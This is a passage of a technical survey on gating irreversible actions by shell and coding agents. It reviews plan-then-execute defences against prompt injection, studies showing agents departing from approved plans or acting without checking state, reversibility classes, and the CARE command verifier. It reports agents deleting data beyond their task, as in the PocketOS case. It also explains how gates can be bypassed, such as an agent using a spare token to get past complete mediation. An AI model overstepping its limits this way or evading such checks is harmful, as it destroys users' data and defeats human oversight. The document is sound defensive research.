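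Sinha concedes that the filter does not prevent harm done with permitted tools. AnovaX types without checking the screen, so if another window has come to the front, the text goes to the wrong window even though the filter approved the plan.

### When the plan depends on what the agent finds

Shell tasks often can't be planned before the agent has inspected the system. If a user asks an agent to free 20 GB on a server, the right steps depend on what is using the space. A plan written beforehand will be either too specific to be useful or as vague as "delete the largest directories", which allows almost anything. Repairing a program is similar, because the programmer has to read the error and open a file before knowing which file to open next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to commit to a set of commands when the choice depends on earlier results.

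A planner can prepare for some of this. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest writing alternatives into the plan, such as a second tool to try if the first fails. The server plan could include a loop that measures every directory called `cache` and deletes those above a certain size. The untrusted results then determine only which of the actions already in the plan are run. This works for situations the planner can foresee, but much of a coding agent's value comes from handling unexpected ones.

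The usual answer is to replan using the results so far. AnovaX does this when an important step fails. In one of Sinha's tests, the assistant could not open "google chrome" because the program had another name on that computer, and the recovery loop completed the request with a web search. Each new batch of steps goes through the same filter as the first plan, and the loop stops after six turns.

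Replanning gives up the original argument for security. If the results include text from a file, the planner has read that text, and the next plan is no longer based only on trusted information. Any remaining protection comes from the check on the new plan. For AnovaX the loss is small, because no plan can contain a delete tool. A shell agent needs to be able to delete things, so the check has to determine whether each deletion belongs to the task, which fixing the plan in advance was supposed to make unnecessary.

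Developers can limit what information the planner receives from the results. Several of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' designs allow untrusted text to reach the rest of the system only as a yes or no, a number or a choice from a fixed list, none of which can carry an instruction. On the full server, the planner could receive the sizes of numbered directories without their names, since an attacker may control file names too. It could then decide to delete directory 4 because it is the largest, without receiving its name, `customer-photos`. The restriction that blocks injected instructions therefore also withholds information the planner should have before deleting anything.

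A more practical compromise for shell work is to let the agent replan freely if the new steps only read, but require a person to approve any new step that deletes or overwrites something. These approvals bring back interruptions, and the approach depends on the gate detecting which commands are destructive. Replanning also takes time and money. Del Rosario and colleagues report that a single planning call for a complex task can use 3,000 to 4,500 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for).

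### Deletions that the planner proposes itself

Plan-then-execute prevents untrusted text from adding steps to the plan, but it doesn't protect against a bad deletion that the planner itself puts there. If a user asks an agent to tidy the shop project and the planner classifies `src` as clutter, the first plan will contain `delete_directory("/srv/shop/src")`, and the executor will run it. A rule that checks the path's origin and requires it to be trusted would still allow the deletion, because Nikolaou and colleagues count a value that the planner writes directly into the plan as trusted.

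An agent can take a destructive action without an attacker being involved, as happened in the PocketOS case. A planner that replanned after the credential error could have proposed the same deletion to fix it.

Another check has to stop a deletion that the planner itself proposes. Del Rosario and colleagues propose giving each agent a fixed role, so that an agent with a read-only role cannot delete anything even if the plan includes a deletion. Rules about the whole plan can also help. Nikolaou and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, the planner, a request from a hurried user who wanted to skip the approval and isolate a computer at once, and it left the approval step out of its plan. CaMeL did not block the plan, because no value in it came from a suspect source, but CaMeLoT rejected it for breaking the rule on approval.

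Role permissions and approval rules both apply to kinds of action named in advance. If the agent's job includes deleting directories, its role has to permit deletion, and an approval rule will send the same person the same question whether the agent is trying to delete `/srv/shop/src` or `/srv/shop/old-exports`.

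## Whether the executor carries out the approved plan

Approving a plan protects a user only if the executor then carries out that plan. Ordinary code that works through a list of steps will follow it, but a language model that receives the plan as text may skip a step, change the order or add something. The ReAct loop has no mechanism to prevent this. An executor that follows the plan exactly can still do damage if the files or servers have changed since approval.

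### How often agents depart from their own plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model wrote a plan for each task and then attempted the task in a ReAct loop, with the plan in its context. The tasks came from four standard test sets. ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, Mind2Web and WebArena consist of tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified consists of user-reported problems to fix in real software projects.

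Fixed rules then matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. A run counted as following the plan only if every step the rules could score appeared among the actions in the planned order. Extra actions between steps did not count against it.

| Test set | Tasks | Runs that kept the plan | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% |
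| Mind2Web | 1,341 | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% |
| WebArena | 204 | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the three models. (The paper's abstract gives 22–45% for the test sets other than WebArena, but that range omits Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench.) Software repair is the closest of these tasks to shell work, and the best model followed its plan in only a quarter of the repair runs. Results were poor almost everywhere for plans whose subgoals had their own steps.

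The exact percentages are uncertain. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two judges always agree, was only 0.35, and the fixed rules agreed with each person about as well. The drop from short plans to long ones is too large for this disagreement alone to explain. But departing from a plan isn't always a mistake, since an agent that sensibly skips an unnecessary step also fails the test.

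For gating, some departures from the approved plan matter more than others. Suppose the plan is to back up a database and then drop its old tables. An agent that skips the backup would rightly fail the test, but one that makes the backup, deletes something not in the plan and then drops the tables would pass, because the rules don't penalize extra actions. The figures therefore don't measure how often an agent adds a dangerous step, which was the failure at PocketOS.

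### Executors that enforce the plan

Oota and colleagues also built four executors, each for one kind of plan. The model names the kind it wants, and ordinary code passes the task to the matching executor:

- The predefined executor follows a complete plan without replanning.
- The sequential executor carries out one step at a time and may revise the rest.
- The hierarchical executor splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers.
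- The search executor writes up to four rival plans, runs each from a fresh copy of the environment, and has a model choose the best result.

These executors keep to the structure of the plan because code decides which step comes next. Oota and colleagues did not score them with the matching rules, so the comparison is between a measured failure rate and a property of the design. That seems fair for the order of the steps, but an executor that follows the order may still not finish the plan. With a limit of 24 actions per task, the predefined executor completed its whole plan in 54–73% of ALFWorld runs and in 1% of SWE-bench runs. For an agent that deletes things, stopping halfway can be worse than not starting. The sequential executor completed every plan on both test sets, but it may have rewritten the plan along the way, in which case the plan it completed was not the one a person would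 have approved at the start.

Enforcing the structure also helped agents complete tasks. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% with the plan in the context to 84% with the hierarchical executor and 92% with search. On SWE-bench the gain was smaller, from 36% to 44%. However, search cannot be used for irreversible actions, because each attempt needs a fresh environment and a production database cannot be reset once an attempt has dropped it.

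They also had a model grade ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next, and the grades barely correlated with success (between −0.18 and 0.18). A human reviewer who knows the system might judge better, but a plan that reads well is weak evidence that the run will succeed.

### Acting without checking the state

An action can be in the plan, in its proper place, and still be wrong for the current state of the system. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, measured how often this happens by writing out the rules of each test environment in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects. If γ(s, a) stands for the state that results from taking action a in state s, it is undefined whenever the preconditions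 of a do not hold in s. A plan a₁, …, a_T that starts in state s₀ is executable only if

γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) is defined for every step t, where s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t).

One of the environments is a group of servers that share traffic. Its rule for switching off a server is

```
power-off(server) requires:  online(server)  and  load(server) = 0
```

so an agent that switches off a server still handling traffic has violated a precondition. The other environments involve stacking blocks, a robot with two grippers, parcel deliveries and hospital beds. The models received the rules in plain English, and a separate program, the validator, checked every action against the formal version.

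Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on 50 tasks, ten of them impossible. They describe the plans as 2 to 30 actions long, although five of the parcel tasks need between 39 and 63. When the models wrote a whole plan in advance, 46–64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions did not hold, depending on the prompt. When the models worked as agents, taking one action at a time, such an action ended the run, and 66–68% of runs on solvable tasks ended this way.

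The agents had a tool for reading the current state, and their instructions advised them to use it when unsure. They used it before 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the runs in which an agent took any action, it never used the tool.

Working step by step also lowered the success rate. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks with a plan written in advance and 40% as an agent. The environment didn't cause this drop, because an agent could have read the full task in four calls, written the same plan and carried it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed too confidently to single actions before they had a complete plan. This is some support for plan-then-execute, but the planner in these tasks can know everything at the start, which isn't possible on a full disk with unknown contents.

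Adding a critic, a second model call that reviewed each action before it ran, barely reduced violations. They ended 66% of runs with the critic and 67% without it, while the share of runs that used up their allowance of calls rose from 0.6% to 15%. The critic was not an independent check here, since it used the same model as the agent, saw only the record the agent had already seen, and could not read the state itself.

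Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues advise developers to have a validator, rather than the model, make this check and block inapplicable actions before they run. The agent would then get an error message instead of causing an accident. Nobody has tested whether it would recover sensibly from the error or try another equally unsuitable action.

The study tested four models, all now old, and ran each setup only once. It left out models trained to reason at length, which may well check more carefully. More importantly for gating, neither planning study measured destructive commands. The agents moved pillows, filled in web forms, edited code and rearranged imaginary hospital beds. It is reasonable to infer, though neither study tested it, that an agent that skips planned steps and acts without looking in these settings will sometimes do so before a deletion.

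A validator can also enforce only the conditions someone has written down. The server rule protects live traffic because its author included `load = 0`. The `rm` command needs only an existing folder and permission to write to it, so a developer would have to add a rule that the path must be inside the cache.

### Changes between approval and execution

Some time always passes between approving an action and executing it, and the system can change in the meantime. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It can occur even when the executor follows the approved plan and there is no attacker.

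Suppose the gate checks the command that clears the build cache. It looks up `$CACHE_DIR`, finds the value `build/cache`, and shows the user the full path, `/srv/shop/build/cache`. The user approves the command an hour later. By then the session has timed out, so the executor opens a new shell, where `$CACHE_DIR` is not set. The command has the same text the user approved, but it now deletes the whole project.

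Sending the executor the full path instead of the variable would prevent that accident, but other things can change too. A colleague might have put the only copy of a customer export in `build/cache`. An administrator might have given the agent's account write access to a folder it could only read before, so a deletion that would have failed now succeeds. If `/srv/shop` is a link to the current version of the site, somebody might have pointed it at a different version.

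### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform, the infrastructure tool involved in Grigorev's database loss, has a feature designed for this delay. `terraform plan` compares the user's written configuration with the existing infrastructure and lists what it would create, change or destroy. The `-out` option saves this list to a file, and running `terraform apply` with that file makes only the listed changes. HashiCorp, the company that makes Terraform, says in its tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* that this guarantees the changes match those a team approved, even if they run later or on another machine.

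The file records the Terraform version, the configuration, the values of input variables, and the state before the plan. For each resource, it gives the planned action and the values before and after. In the tutorial's example, changing one secret value forces Terraform to delete a resource and create a new one, since it cannot update that resource in place. A reviewer who read only the edit to the configuration could easily miss the deletion, but the plan lists it as "1 to destroy". The plan marks some values, such as the identifier of a new server, as known only after the change.

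Nobody can alter a saved Terraform plan when applying it. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that users cannot add planning options at that stage because the plan already contains the final decisions.

Terraform also rejects a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made. Each snapshot of that record has a "lineage", an identifier shared by a series of snapshots, and a "serial", a number that goes up with each new one. A reply on HashiCorp's forum, in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that both must exactly match those in the plan. If the plan was made from snapshot 41 and another run has since written snapshot 42, Terraform stops with the error "Saved plan is stale", and the user has to make a new plan. Another forum answer, in *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, suggests comparing the text of the old and new plans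 to find the difference. HashiCorp also says that Terraform locks the record during the apply step so that no other Terraform run can change it.

The check on serial numbers is strict and takes little computation, but it produces both false denials and false approvals. The user who started the forum thread on stale plans complained that Terraform had rejected a plan although the content of the record was the same as before. A false denial like this requires a new plan and perhaps a new approval.

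Misses are more serious. The check compares two versions of Terraform's own record, not the infrastructure itself. If somebody changes a server by hand through the cloud provider's website, the record doesn't change and the old plan still passes. HashiCorp's *Run modes and options* describes a separate mode for updating the record to match such changes. The record also doesn't normally include the rows in a database. If a team approved deleting an empty test database on Monday and a colleague loaded the only copy of some results into it on Tuesday, Terraform would still delete it on Wednesday.

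A saved plan also doesn't prove that a person approved it. Terraform applies the file without prompting for confirmation, even when the plan includes deletions, because it treats passing the file as approval. An agent with a shell and the right credentials could therefore create a plan and apply it in two commands. Grigorev's manual reviews add the missing human decision. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, similarly never applies a saved plan until somebody confirms it. It may also discard plans that nobody confirms within a few weeks, which limits how old an approval can get.

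### A saved plan for the build cache

The shell has no equivalent of `terraform plan`, because it doesn't work out the effects of a command before running it. A developer could build a small version for deletions, though. For the build cache, the gate would save the real target and a list of its contents along with the approval, and compare them again before the executor acted:

```
At approval:   target    /srv/shop/build/cache
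               contents  list of files, with sizes and dates
At execution:  same target and same contents  ->  delete
               anything different             ->  ask again
```

If the variable had lost its value over lunch, the target would be `/srv/shop` and the gate would stop the command. The gate would also catch the customer export, because the list of files would have changed.

A build cache changes constantly. If another build ran during lunch, the gate would refuse a harmless deletion and interrupt the user again. The developer could have the gate compare only the target and ignore the contents, which would avoid the interruption but lose the export. As a compromise, the gate could ignore new files of the types the compiler produces and ask about anything else. Some gates tie an approval to the exact contents of the files it covers, which suits source code better than a cache.

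Even then, a program can add a file between the comparison and the deletion. Terraform's lock keeps out other Terraform runs, but an ordinary folder has no lock that every program respects. The executor can get most of the same protection by renaming the folder first, then comparing its contents with the approved list, and only then deleting it. If a program saves a file to `build/cache` after the renaming, the file won't go into the renamed folder, so the executor won't delete it.

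## Ranking actions by whether they can be undone

Most commands do no lasting harm, and a shell agent that needed a person's approval for every one would be tiresome to use. A gate for irreversible actions therefore needs a way to identify them. Several designs rank actions in advance by how well someone could recover from them, and the gate allows, holds or refuses each action partly based on its rank.

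Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for the tools that agents call, each with a suggested rule for how much an agent may do by itself:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent. | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there before. | Act, then notify the user |
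| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost. | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it. | Never act without explicit authorisation |

R3 also includes changes to access rights, credentials and the availability of a service.

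An action is R1 only if a full copy of the previous state exists, the agent already has permission to restore it without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. By this definition, the PocketOS deletion would have been R3 at best, since the customer needed Railway's staff to recover the data. A message deliberately sent to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because the recipients may already have read it.

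### How a tool gets its class

Each tool has a record that gives its class and the reason for it. The class is based on the tool's broadest effect, but rules can lower it for particular arguments. For example, a rule can lower a file-editing tool's class when the arguments specify only a preview. The classifier applies the first rule that matches. If no rule matches, the tool keeps its original class, and a tool with no record normally gets R4. The classifier is deterministic and uses no model, although people and models write the records.

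Waghmare and Sufi advise developers to lower a call's class only when it has a narrow form that they know is safe. The absence of an alarming word is not enough. For example, a database query that begins with `SELECT` normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something.

In the software they tested, the default gate requires approval for R2, R3 and R4 actions. R0 and R1 actions are subject only to the agent's existing permissions. Wrongly labeling an action R1 is therefore more dangerous than wrongly labeling it R3, because the R1 label can let the action skip approval.

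### How often the labels are wrong

Waghmare and Sufi drafted records for 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, with help from AI. They labelled 333 tools R0 and 115 R4. All 738 checks of the rules gave the expected class, but the expected classes came from the same rules, so the checks show that the code follows the rules without testing whether the rules are right.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of these ratings, 75 matched the original labels, 67 were higher and six were lower. Agreement was lowest for the 31 tools labeled R1. Sufi kept one in R1 and moved the other 30 to a higher class, where the default gate would require confirmation for them.

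The review doesn't establish which labels are correct. Sufi helped write the paper and saw the AI's suggestions before rating most of the tools, and some disagreements come from different assumptions about who might see a change. At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong. It put a browser search tool in R0 and missed an option that writes the results to a file. Still, if two passes over the same tools agree only half the time, a developer should check such a list before installing it.

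Labels from the tools' makers are no easy substitute. MCP, for instance, lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their classes for 481 tools, the result differed from their own label for 118. A gate that relied on the hints would have skipped approval for 20 tools that required it under the registry, and requested approval for 41 that did not.

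They also replayed recorded runs of simulated office and customer-service tasks, all with the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to count how often a gate would have paused for approval. They could identify the harmful action in 29 runs where an attack succeeded. Their gate would have paused before all 29 of these actions, compared with 18 for a simpler gate that pauses before anything except a read. Their gate would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a web visit as a possible way to leak data, so those cases are little evidence about deletions.

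Their gate would also have triggered 1,904 questions in 1,209 harmless runs, nine times more than the simpler gate. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded would have finished without a question.

### Compensation and the sent email

A similar classification appeared earlier in Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, for a different purpose. Their system handles users who change their minds while an agent is working, so it needs to know which completed steps it can take back. It has four classes:

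- **Idempotent** actions, such as reading a file, do not change the outside world.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse, as creating a file does.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. Cancelling a booked ticket for a fee is an example.
- **Irreversible** actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Deleting unique data without a backup belongs here.

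The name "idempotent" is misleading for a gate. In mathematics an action a is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once:

exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a)

Zhai and colleagues include this formula in their definition, but deleting a folder also satisfies it, because deleting it again changes nothing. A gate has to use the verbal description instead, which is that the action leaves the world unchanged.

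They class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would put the same email in R4 if it went to an outsider. A correction may be enough if the dinner plans have changed, but it doesn't help if the email contained a password. A gate should use the stricter class, because it acts before anyone knows whether a correction will be enough.

Zhai and colleagues ran 1,008 tests with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, comparing five ways of handling a change of request. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request, undoes the work from there and replans. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded 0.78 steps per run, while starting from scratch scored 3.17 and discarded 11.41. The simulated tools were already labelled by class, so the tests don't show whether anyone can label real tools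 correctly. The results do support planning irreversible steps as late as possible.

### POLAR's graded score

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the classes with a score from 0 to 1. A human curator writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of actions that would undo the change, and checks any conditions against the current data. Each undo step u gets a score φ(u):

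```
exact inverse:                     φ = w
reversible under a condition:      φ = w if the condition holds, otherwise 0
compensable:                       φ = w × (1 − loss)
uses up something irreplaceable:   φ = 0
has an effect outside the system:  φ = 0
```

Here w is the curator's confidence in the entry, and loss is the cost of compensation, such as a cancellation fee. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, min φ(u), and POLAR blocks the action if this score is below 0.80 or if it finds no sequence. In an invented example, an entry with w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and passes. With a loss of 0.20, it scores 0.76 and POLAR blocks the action.

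A score of 0.76 could mean either that the curator is unsure whether an exact inverse works, or that the curator is nearly certain the action can be undone, but with some loss or extra effort. Somebody deciding whether to approve the action would want to know which.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, business and safety method. Compared with no gate, POLAR raised the average task reward, which is scored from 0 to 1, in eight of the 18 model-business combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. On shop tasks, five of the six models did worse, and one of them lost 0.24.

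The losses in the shop probably come from refusing ordinary requests. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system, even though customers may well have asked for them. Kang and colleagues had no labels for which blocked actions were harmful, so they could not count false denials or misses. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm was prevented.

It is also unclear whether the scores helped. In another test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues had POLAR accept only exact inverses. The airline's entries contained none, so the gate blocked nearly every change. The reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in its own test. For a weak agent that often makes wrong bookings, blocking nearly every change may work as well as a careful ranking.

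POLAR's decisions also depend on the curator's entries being complete. If a tool can change a booking and send the customer a confirmation, but the curator records only how to reverse the booking, POLAR can approve the action with a high score.

### One label for a shell

A label on a tool works reasonably well if the tool does one thing, such as `cancel_reservation`, but a shell can list a folder or erase a disk. If the shell is labeled by the worst it can do, the user has to approve every `ls`, and if it is labeled by its ordinary use, `rm -rf` runs unchecked. Zhai and colleagues describe a task by the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible, which can only be 0% or 100% for an agent whose only tool is a shell.

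Classifying each command by its arguments is better, but the same command can still belong in several classes. Applying Waghmare and Sufi's definitions to the shop project gives:

| Command | Situation | Class |
|---|---|---|
| `ls /srv/shop` | Any | R0 |
| `rm -rf /srv/shop/build/cache` | The next build recreates the files in a few minutes | R2 |
| `rm /srv/shop/notes.txt` | Git holds the current version and the agent can restore it | R1 |
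| `rm /srv/shop/notes.txt` | Only an administrator can restore the backup | R3 |
| `rm /srv/shop/notes.txt` | No other copy exists | R4 |

The gate has to check Git and the backup system to tell whether deleting `notes.txt` can be undone. CARE scores the command's text, which doesn't contain this information. The same is true for cloud resources. The volume ID in the PocketOS request, for example, doesn't show whether the volume can be restored.

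Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests show that even for ordinary tools, whether an action can be undone depends on the situation. They had labelled Git's commit tool R1 because a command called a soft reset can undo a commit. This worked for ordinary commits, but when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. When a closed browser tab was reopened, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, Safari did not, and none of them restored text in a rich-text editor.

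Undoing an action can also destroy someone else's work. In the file tests, the agent edited a file, another writer changed it afterwards, and the test program then restored the agent's saved copy, which erased the later change every time. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row added since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a recovery test that compared only the first and last states would have passed.

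Developers can make some actions restorable by saving a copy first. Waghmare and Sufi allow a lower class for such an action if the system confirms the copy before the call. If the copy fails, the original class applies again. The executor could, for example, move `notes.txt` to a holding folder instead of deleting it. But this uses disk space, which is a problem when the agent is deleting files because the disk is full. In the replay, saving copies removed only one of the 1,904 approvals in harmless runs, because few of those runs contained suitable file changes.

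### KAIJU's three tests

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe an agent system in which ordinary code compares a rank with a limit before every tool call. A model plans the calls, and the gate then applies three tests. For tool t, arguments p and user u, all of these must hold:

```
t ∈ S                  the tool is in scope
I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c)    its impact is within both limits
C(t, p, u) = allow     an outside clearance service agrees
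```

The first test checks whether the tool is on S, the list of tools the agent may use. The system hides tools outside the list from the planner and rejects any call to them.

The second compares the call's impact, I, with two limits, and the model sets none of these values. Impact is 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting, and the tool's author supplies the function that calculates it from the arguments. The limit σ, called intent, depends on who started the task and is 0 for a routine scheduled job, 1 for a human operator and 2 for an explicit override. Policy sets the other limit, c, for each tool. The lower limit applies, so raising one does not get a call past the other.

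The gate calls the clearance service only if both tests pass. It sends the tool's name, the arguments and the user's identity, and the service can apply local rules about particular files or machines. If the service doesn't answer, the gate refuses the call. Clearance comes last because it requires a network request, while the other tests take almost no time.

Suppose, with invented values, that a user has explicitly permitted deletions, but the operator has capped the shell at 1 so that the agent can use it for diagnosis:

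```
σ = 2 (explicit override)    c = 1 (cap on the shell)
min(σ, c) = 1

df -h /srv/shop                 I = 0    0 ≤ 1    ask the clearance service
rm -rf /srv/shop/build/cache    I = 2    2 > 1    refuse
```

The gate forwards `df` to the clearance service because the command only reports free disk space. It refuses the deletion without contacting the service, and the disk stays full.

If the operator raises the cap to 2, the cache deletion passes the second test, but so does `rm -rf /srv/shop/src`, because both are deletions and have the same impact. KAIJU's scale ranks operations by kind, not by whether anyone can recover from them, so the clearance service has to distinguish the cache from the source code. Overwriting the only copy of a file is presumably a write, with an impact of 1, although the loss is just as permanent.

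For a shell, the impact function also has to recognise a deletion from the command's text, which Guerin and Guerin acknowledge it does by pattern matching. `make clean`, a common way to remove built files, contains no `rm`. If the patterns missed it, the function would give the command too low an impact, and even a correct comparison with the limits would use the wrong number.

KAIJU doesn't tell the model why a call failed, or even that the gate blocked it. Guerin and Guerin argue that this stops the model from learning the gate's rules by trial and error. The drawback is that the model responds to a refusal as it would to any other failure, by trying other arguments or another tool. Each new attempt goes through the gate, but more attempts mean more chances to reach a call whose impact somebody has set too low. For deletions, it would be safer to stop and tell the user about the refusal.

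Guerin and Guerin tested speed and task completion, not safety. They ran 40 queries through three versions of KAIJU and a ReAct agent. On the ten hardest, which required calculations with current astronomical data, KAIJU's fastest version took 25.2 seconds on average and finished all ten, while ReAct took 43.7 seconds and finished eight. On 127 questions from GAIA, a test of research and reasoning, one version of KAIJU answered 15.7% correctly and ReAct 12.6%.

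Every version, including the ReAct agent, ran with the gate on, so these results can't show what it contributed. Guerin and Guerin did not count the dangerous calls the gate stopped or the harmless ones it refused. They claim "safety at no cost" because the gate's checks add less than a millisecond, but that figure leaves out the useful work lost when the gate refuses harmless calls.

### What the Command Gate theorem guarantees

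Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state a theorem about gates of this general kind. In their design, the Command Gate, the model can only propose structured actions from a finite set A. A function checks each proposal:

auth(action, arguments, context) ∈ {allow, deny}

If auth returns "allow", trusted code turns the action into a real tool call. The theorem guarantees that nothing the model writes can make the system run an action outside A or one that auth denies. It requires auth to be deterministic and free of language models, and complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the gate.

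If the gate is the only way to run an action and it runs only what auth allows, a denied action can't run. The model's persuasiveness makes no difference, because the model doesn't compute the authorization decision. The theorem is useful because it tells a developer what to verify. For instance, an agent that can find a spare token and send its own request to a cloud provider breaks complete mediation, because the request bypasses the gate.

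But the theorem takes the policy as given. Suppose a developer labels `delete_volume` as restorable because the provider keeps backups, without knowing that deleting the volume also deletes them. The policy allows restorable actions, so auth returns "allow" and the gate runs the deletion. The data is lost even though every condition of the theorem holds. Bhattarai and Vu say that they guarantee authorisation, not overall safety, and that an agent can do harm with actions it is allowed to take.

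A mistake in the code that carries out an allowed action has the same effect. If the gate allows `clear_cache(project="shop")` but the code behind it builds the path from an empty variable, that code deletes the project. Bhattarai and Vu therefore count this code among the parts that developers must keep small and check carefully.

Bhattarai and Vu's design also excludes free-form execution, so it can't include a general shell. They see this restriction as a strength. Developers can add any legitimate operation to the set, but each one needs a correct label as well as a definition. Bhattarai and Vu also propose that a good gate should wrongly block less than 5% of harmless actions and reduce task success by less than 10%, but they report no measurements against these targets.

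## Checking a shell command before it runs: the CARE verifier

A gate doesn't have to interpret shell text when actions are structured, but coding agents generally use an ordinary shell, so the gate has to predict what a command will do from its text. CARE, a verifier from July 2026, does most of this with fixed code and uses a language model only for borderline commands. Its developers published their scoring tables and tested it on harmful and harmless commands, so many of its mistakes can be traced to a particular number in a table.

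### Why shell text is hard to judge

Before running a command, the shell fills in variables and `~` and replaces `*` with a list of matching file names. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) calls this word expansion and warns that it can easily give a program too many or too few arguments. The paper mentions a script for Steam, the games platform, that wiped users' hard drives because of a misunderstanding about expansion. The mistake in the build-cache example is therefore much older than coding agents.

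Commands that look alike can differ greatly in risk. *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures* (Notaro, Haeri and colleagues, 2024) studies commands that human operators ran on Huawei's cloud servers. Using `rm` to delete one dated log file is low risk, but using it to delete everything in `/bin`, which holds the system's own programs, is high risk. Printing a list of file names is harmless, but passing the same list to `rm` deletes every file on it, even though the names don't appear in the command.

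The effect also depends on what is on the disk. For example, a plain `rm notes` deletes `notes` if it is a file but fails if it is a directory. *Caruca* (2025) describes Shseer, a tool that works out what a script would do to the file system without running it. Shseer needs a complete specification of each program's effects and the conditions they depend on. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) discusses another analyser, ABash, which has found real bugs but may miss others or report false ones because the shell language is so dynamic.

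People find shell commands hard to judge too. *ShellVis* (2026) cites a panel of specialists who blamed obscure syntax, hidden state and irreversible operations. A gate that reads only the command's text will sometimes block safe commands and allow harmful ones, so the important questions are how often it errs and on which commands.

### How CARE scores a command

CARE receives one command at a time. It also has the locations of the workspace (the project folder) and the home directory, and it can look up file information to follow links. It first rewrites the command into a standard form, without running any of it, so that equivalent commands look alike in the later checks. A parser then separates the programs, arguments, pipes and redirections. If the parser fails and the text contains a high-risk term, CARE denies the command.

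Fixed code then assigns four scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What it rates | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The kind of operation | 0 for reading, 0.15 for copying a local file, 0.40 for a network transfer, 1.00 for a destructive command |
| Path | The most sensitive file involved | 0 for anything in the workspace, 0.10 for reading a system file, 0.70 for writing one, 0.85 for any access to cloud credentials |
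| Pattern | The strongest match among 139 known risky patterns | 0 for no match, up to 1.00 |
| Structure | The riskiest way the command is put together | 0 for a simple command, 0.05 for an ordinary pipe, 0.30 for inserting one command's output into another |

The meaning score comes from a list of about 250 programs, and certain flags or targets can raise it. The path score treats reading and writing differently, so CARE doesn't refuse a harmless read of a system file just because the file is in a sensitive folder.

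The pattern score depends partly on where a rule came from. CARE multiplies the rule's confidence by 1.00 if the rule comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques; by 0.85 if it comes from GTFOBins, a list of ordinary Unix programs that attackers misuse; and by 0.60 if the developers wrote it. Only 19 of the 139 rules concern destruction. The others cover behaviour such as stealing credentials or downloading and running a program.

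CARE adds the four scores with these weights and compares the total with two thresholds:

```
score = 0.30 × meaning + 0.30 × path + 0.30 × pattern + 0.10 × structure

below 0.15               allow
0.15 to just under 0.35  warn
0.35 or more             deny
```

The developers chose the weights and thresholds using 1,313 commands kept out of the main test. The total is a sum of hand-set numbers, so a score of 0.30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of harm.

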